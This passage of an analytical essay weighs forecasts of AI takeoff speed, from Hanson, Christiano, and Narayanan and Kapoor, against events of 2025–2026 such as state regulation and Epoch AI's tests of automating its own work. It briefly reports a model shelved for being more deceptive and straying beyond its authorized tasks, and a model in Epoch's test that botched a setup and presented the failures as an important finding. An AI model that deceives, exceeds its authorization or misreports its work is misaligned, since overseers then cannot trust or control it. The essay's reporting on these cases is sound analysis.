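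### Attention and action in 2025 and 2026

Christiano claimed that people would notice AI's importance and have time to respond before it became overwhelmingly powerful, but not that they would respond well. The events of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger evidence that people would notice than that they would act effectively.

American states have begun to regulate the most advanced AI. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California's law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

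Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. The legislators responded to the problem, but their schedule suits a slower technology. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, it will grow about 32-fold between the signing and the first audits.

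AI also became an issue in the November 2026 congressional elections. Another law firm, WilmerHale, found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These effects are already visible, as one would expect from the argument about weaker systems, but they have little to do with losing control of AI. The newsletter Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In its view, strong AI legislation had also become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

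Voters and politicians are paying attention, but the country is not "freaking out". Christiano was describing a later stage, after AI has transformed the economy, which has not happened yet. Yudkowsky's view also allows for useful AI and public concern before a sudden takeoff, so the attention so far does not settle which of them is right.

AI companies now publish some of the most useful warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were handling much of the troubleshooting its staff once did, according to Fortune (2026). People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents finished successfully. Governments can therefore learn that AI is taking over parts of AI research while people are still doing the rest, but they depend on the companies for this information.

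OpenAI has also shown that weaker systems can reveal problems in time for someone to act. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff to allow this kind of experiment. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision did not delay the series for long.

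On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

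## Whether the long time scales should have been dropped

Writers who expect slow change have defended two long time scales. One is the wait until AI can do what people do, which Hanson came to put at a century or more. The other is the lag between the arrival of such AI and its effects on the economy, which some writers expect to last decades. Either estimate could be wrong without the other. If AI matched people in 2030 but hospitals and factories took until 2070 to make full use of it, only the first estimate would be wrong.

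Different people now defend each of the two time scales. Hanson expects a long wait and then a quick transition. Many of today's skeptics expect the reverse, according to Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* in Planned Obsolescence. She writes that a decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even people who worry little about AI often expect AGI within ten years, but she suspects many of them think transforming the physical world will take very long.

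### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than AGI because it includes physical work. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave dates for an even stricter standard, AI that could build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures most of its energy).

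| Forecast made | By whom | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Even chance by 2061 |
| 2019 | Hanson | At least a century away, perhaps several |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Even chance by 2060 |
| 2023 | Hanson | An economic transition in the next few centuries |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Even chance by 2047 |
| 2023 | Christiano | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 |

None of these dates has passed, so the forecasts can be judged only by how well they fit progress so far. The researchers' date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that progress had surprised them. It surprised them again in mathematics. In 2023 they thought AI was well over a decade away from solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Only three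 years later, in November 2026, Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude.

The researchers also predicted some advances too early. In 2016 they expected that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. AI has generally improved faster at computer work than at manual work, so it could still be far from meeting the survey's standard even if AGI is near.

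Christiano's forecast has held up better than the others, partly because he spread the probability over many decades. But he too underestimated AI in mathematics, giving it only an 8 percent chance of the Olympiad gold medal it won in 2025.

Hanson's estimate fits the record worst. He estimated in 2012 that AI was covering 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability every twenty years. At that pace, it would have covered only another 3.5 to 7 percent by 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with models that prove famous conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

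Hanson had already offered a defense in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said that every AI boom since the 1930s had rested on impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s people thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. Someone with long experience in AI, he said, could look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that had made its problem easier. That list is long for AlphaGo, because Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner. It is much shorter for a single system that writes software, answers legal questions and proves theorems, though such a system still does best where someone can check the answer.

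Hanson also distrusted the surveys. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, contrasted his estimate of a century or more with the 50 years that researchers usually gave, and thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI risk. Hanson replied that researchers gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He thought people are overconfident about distant, abstract events because they neglect messy details. The inconsistency persisted in 2023, when researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so at least one date must be badly wrong. This is a good reason to give the surveys little weight, but not to prefer the later date.

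### Dates from smooth progress

Hanson's argument in 2019 relied heavily on what he called lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large pieces. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, and it might make sense to prepare immediately. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the surprises average out, and it should take two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent.

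He thought the evidence favored many small advances. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large single advance, but thought it no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

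The chance of human-level AI within seven years of the interview was about 3.4 percent if it took a single breakthrough, and practically zero if it took many small advances. To get the second result, Hanson had to assume that progress would come without large jumps and at a roughly constant pace. But progress can speed up without a large jump, as it has in METR's time horizons. AI's record since 2019 therefore supports his view that progress comes in small advances, but not his dates. His own history of growth modes should have made him cautious about assuming a constant pace, because it describes an economy that has more than once sped up about a hundredfold.

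Christiano and Grace were right to leave out the long wait, which has turned out to be the weakest part of Hanson's forecast.

### Hanson's position after 2018

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the foom scenario, but that he had not heard many other reasons to work on AI risk so early. He granted that the original reason was perfectly plausible for anyone who accepted the scenario, because if an AI will appear suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence, people can only act beforehand.

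Hanson discussed only one new argument, Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He had read it as a claim about agency problems, which arise when someone hired to act for another person serves their own interests instead. He objected that economists had not found that smarter agents make these problems worse. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that he had not been describing an agency problem, which baffled Hanson. Hanson ended up thinking that Christiano was worried about a redistribution of wealth, which any large social change can bring.

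They never returned to the disagreement at length. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) wrote that he had been part of the conversation when it was just starting, though a relative skeptic, and that it seemed years since the others had engaged him on it.

Robin Hanson gave his fullest response to language models in *AI Risk, Again*, published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023. He now expected the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster. He thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps as brain emulations but perhaps in "more alien forms", so he was less committed to emulation than he had been in 2008.

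Hanson also now expected the transition itself to last roughly a decade. In 2008 he had given it a few years at most and expected the economy to double every week to month afterwards. This revision changes the result of Christiano's economic test. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year for ten years, taking the doubling time from 15 years to three months. The first one-year doubling then begins about six years into the transition, and output has already tripled over the four years before that. Hanson's original forecast mostly counted as a fast takeoff in the 2018 sense, but his revised forecast is clearly slow.

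Hanson conceded that a foom was logically possible and that each of the three great revolutions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) had probably come from a single underlying innovation. But he pointed out that each time, large parts of the world had grown together, rather than one tiny part suddenly destroying the rest. He was disappointed that so many people gave the scenario a high probability when it was so far from past experience.

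He thought humans could live with imperfect control over AI. Managers and political leaders already take some income at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve, and competition keeps this tolerable. Even if AI-run organizations took two to four times as much, he thought humans would still have a rich and growing future, provided each organization was only a small part of the economy. The estimate assumes that competition still works when most competitors are AIs, which is much of what Christiano doubted.

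Hanson still thought that most work on controlling AI should wait. In *Foom update* (2022), he argued that people in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. In 2023 he added that a decade-long transition would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* objected that anyone predicting a fourth transition from three earlier ones should allow for a very large error. The objection is right, and Hanson's own change from a few years to a decade shows that the earlier transitions only loosely determine the estimate.

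His case for waiting also depends on AI being far off. In the 2019 interview he said it makes sense to build up a research field shortly before people need it, and he thought AI was too far away for that. If AGI is a few years away, the same reasoning favors building the field now. He also wanted researchers to have concrete systems to study, and they now have them. In 2023 he could fairly say that chatbots were nothing like self-improving agents with hidden intentions. That contrast is weaker in 2026, when companies use AI agents in their own AI research and OpenAI has shelved a model partly because it was deceptive.

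Shortly after publishing the 2023 essay, Hanson added a reply to people who thought that models trained to predict text could match humans, given enough data and hardware. He did not dispute this, but said that such a model could not foom unless it was also very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and perhaps not even then. He left open whether existing methods could reach human level while still expecting the transition sometime in the next few centuries, and he did not explain how the two fit together.

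### The case for slow diffusion

The strongest case for long time scales no longer depends on AI being far away. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. People and companies then decide whether to adopt the products, and the effects spread as whole industries reorganize around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in methods need not speed up the later ones. The limits are tightest for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such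 as medical decisions.

Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed their workers' jobs and training. Companies had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

The quality of a new model therefore neither refutes nor confirms this view. When GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom the disappointment had nudged towards their thesis might not have understood it.

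By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had become more explicit about how fast AI itself might improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They still think the transformation of society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to sweep every obstacle aside and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

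Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They go further than many skeptics by asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures. This makes their position more reasonable than a simple prediction of delay, but also less definite. If institutions can reform, the lag could be much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025, but the newer essay gives no figure.

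Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more doubtful that AI will free institutions from human limits. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, organizations will keep many of the committees, rivalries and appeals that slow them down today.

People who expect faster change choose different historical precedents. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry as a whole, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, one technology within the industrial era. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about AI's time frame come mostly from such differences over history, and much less from technical facts. They mention the historian Henry Adams, who extended trends in coal use to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would become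 a straight line to infinity by 2025. Their argument fits the dispute over diffusion well, but it fits the dispute over arrival dates less well, because researchers changed their forecasts when the models improved.

### AI that does the adapting

A sufficiently capable AI could redesign the workplace it was brought into, which electric motors could not do. It could rewrite a company's software, plan a new way of organizing the work and train the staff. It might also start new companies without the old arrangements, so nobody would need to persuade existing companies to change. On this view, the lag would be shorter than it was for earlier technologies, because people had to do all the adapting to those themselves.

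How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years: four to discover, five for paperwork, recruiting patients and waiting for decisions, and three to watch whether patients get better or suffer side effects. If AI makes only the discovery instant, the total falls to eight years. If it also removes the five years of paperwork, recruiting and waiting, the total falls to three, though some of that delay may remain because officials may insist on making the decisions themselves. The last three years depend on human biology, and shortening them would require a simulation good enough for regulators to trust.

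People can keep resisting a technology after its technical problems are solved. Kapoor and colleagues point to opposition to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. Although an AI can write a persuasive application to a regulator, it cannot make a legislature vote. The reply is therefore strong for software and office work, where most of the adapting is done on a computer, and much weaker for medicine, transport and law.

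Recent models have started to do some of this office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. Companies have less need to adapt to an AI like this, since it can use programs made for people and they don't have to replace those programs first. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The gain in speed is impressive, but a company could not yet let such a system update customer records unsupervised.

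In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of its readership, but it has no bearing on how long institutions such as hospitals take to change their procedures.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The reply depends on AI being good enough to do the adapting, and Epoch AI has tested how close existing models are to that. It gave them tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

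In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent. Both models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

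In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best result rose from 65 to 82 percent in a month.

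These results point to the quality of AI's work as a cause of its small economic effect so far, although they are often taken as support for slow diffusion. If a company keeps a job with its employees because AI does it badly, the company is not being slow to adapt. Hong and colleagues suggest that much of the gap between benchmark scores and economic impact comes from work that is good but not good enough. Suppose a job takes an employee ten hours, and checking and repairing an AI's version takes seven, so the company saves three hours. Once the AI's version no longer needs checking, the company saves all ten, even if the last improvement in quality was small.

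Epoch's experience with the one task that passed the standard suggests a short lag. Its staff had included making basic charts in the test but removed the task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. But this is one task at a small organization that studies AI, needs no regulator's permission and loses little if a chart is wrong. A hospital would take longer, so the example is weak evidence about the slow industries that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

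### Where the lag begins

The length of the lag also depends on when one dates AGI's arrival. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said AGI was here, with the launch of GPT-6 Astra. At the same launch Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, compared the model to a research intern. Two months later the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), meaning that it is excellent at some things and poor at others. If Brockman is right, the lag has already begun, but part of it will be spent waiting for AI to get better at work it still does badly.

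Cotra thinks that people with the shortest forecasts often have a mild version of AGI in mind, so their time from AGI to radical superintelligence looks longer than it would under a stricter definition. She therefore prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology changes little, and then achieves centuries of progress in months or less. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories that make its chips and machines, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Skeptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down.

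This measure allows for the physical limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize, because new materials and machines have to be built and tested. It also shows why slow diffusion through the whole economy offers limited protection. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganize, and a government could give the model to a few weapons laboratories first.

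Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The team sees a growing gap between work that a computer can check and work that requires judgment, and plans to repeat the test with newer models. This is good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but it does not show that the limit will last for decades.

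The consequences of passing it would depend on how fast physical technology advanced. If AI made research 50 percent faster, a country with a six-month lead would be only nine months ahead in weapons, measured by the old pace of progress. If research were ten times as fast, the lead could be about five years, and at a thousand times it would be 500 years.
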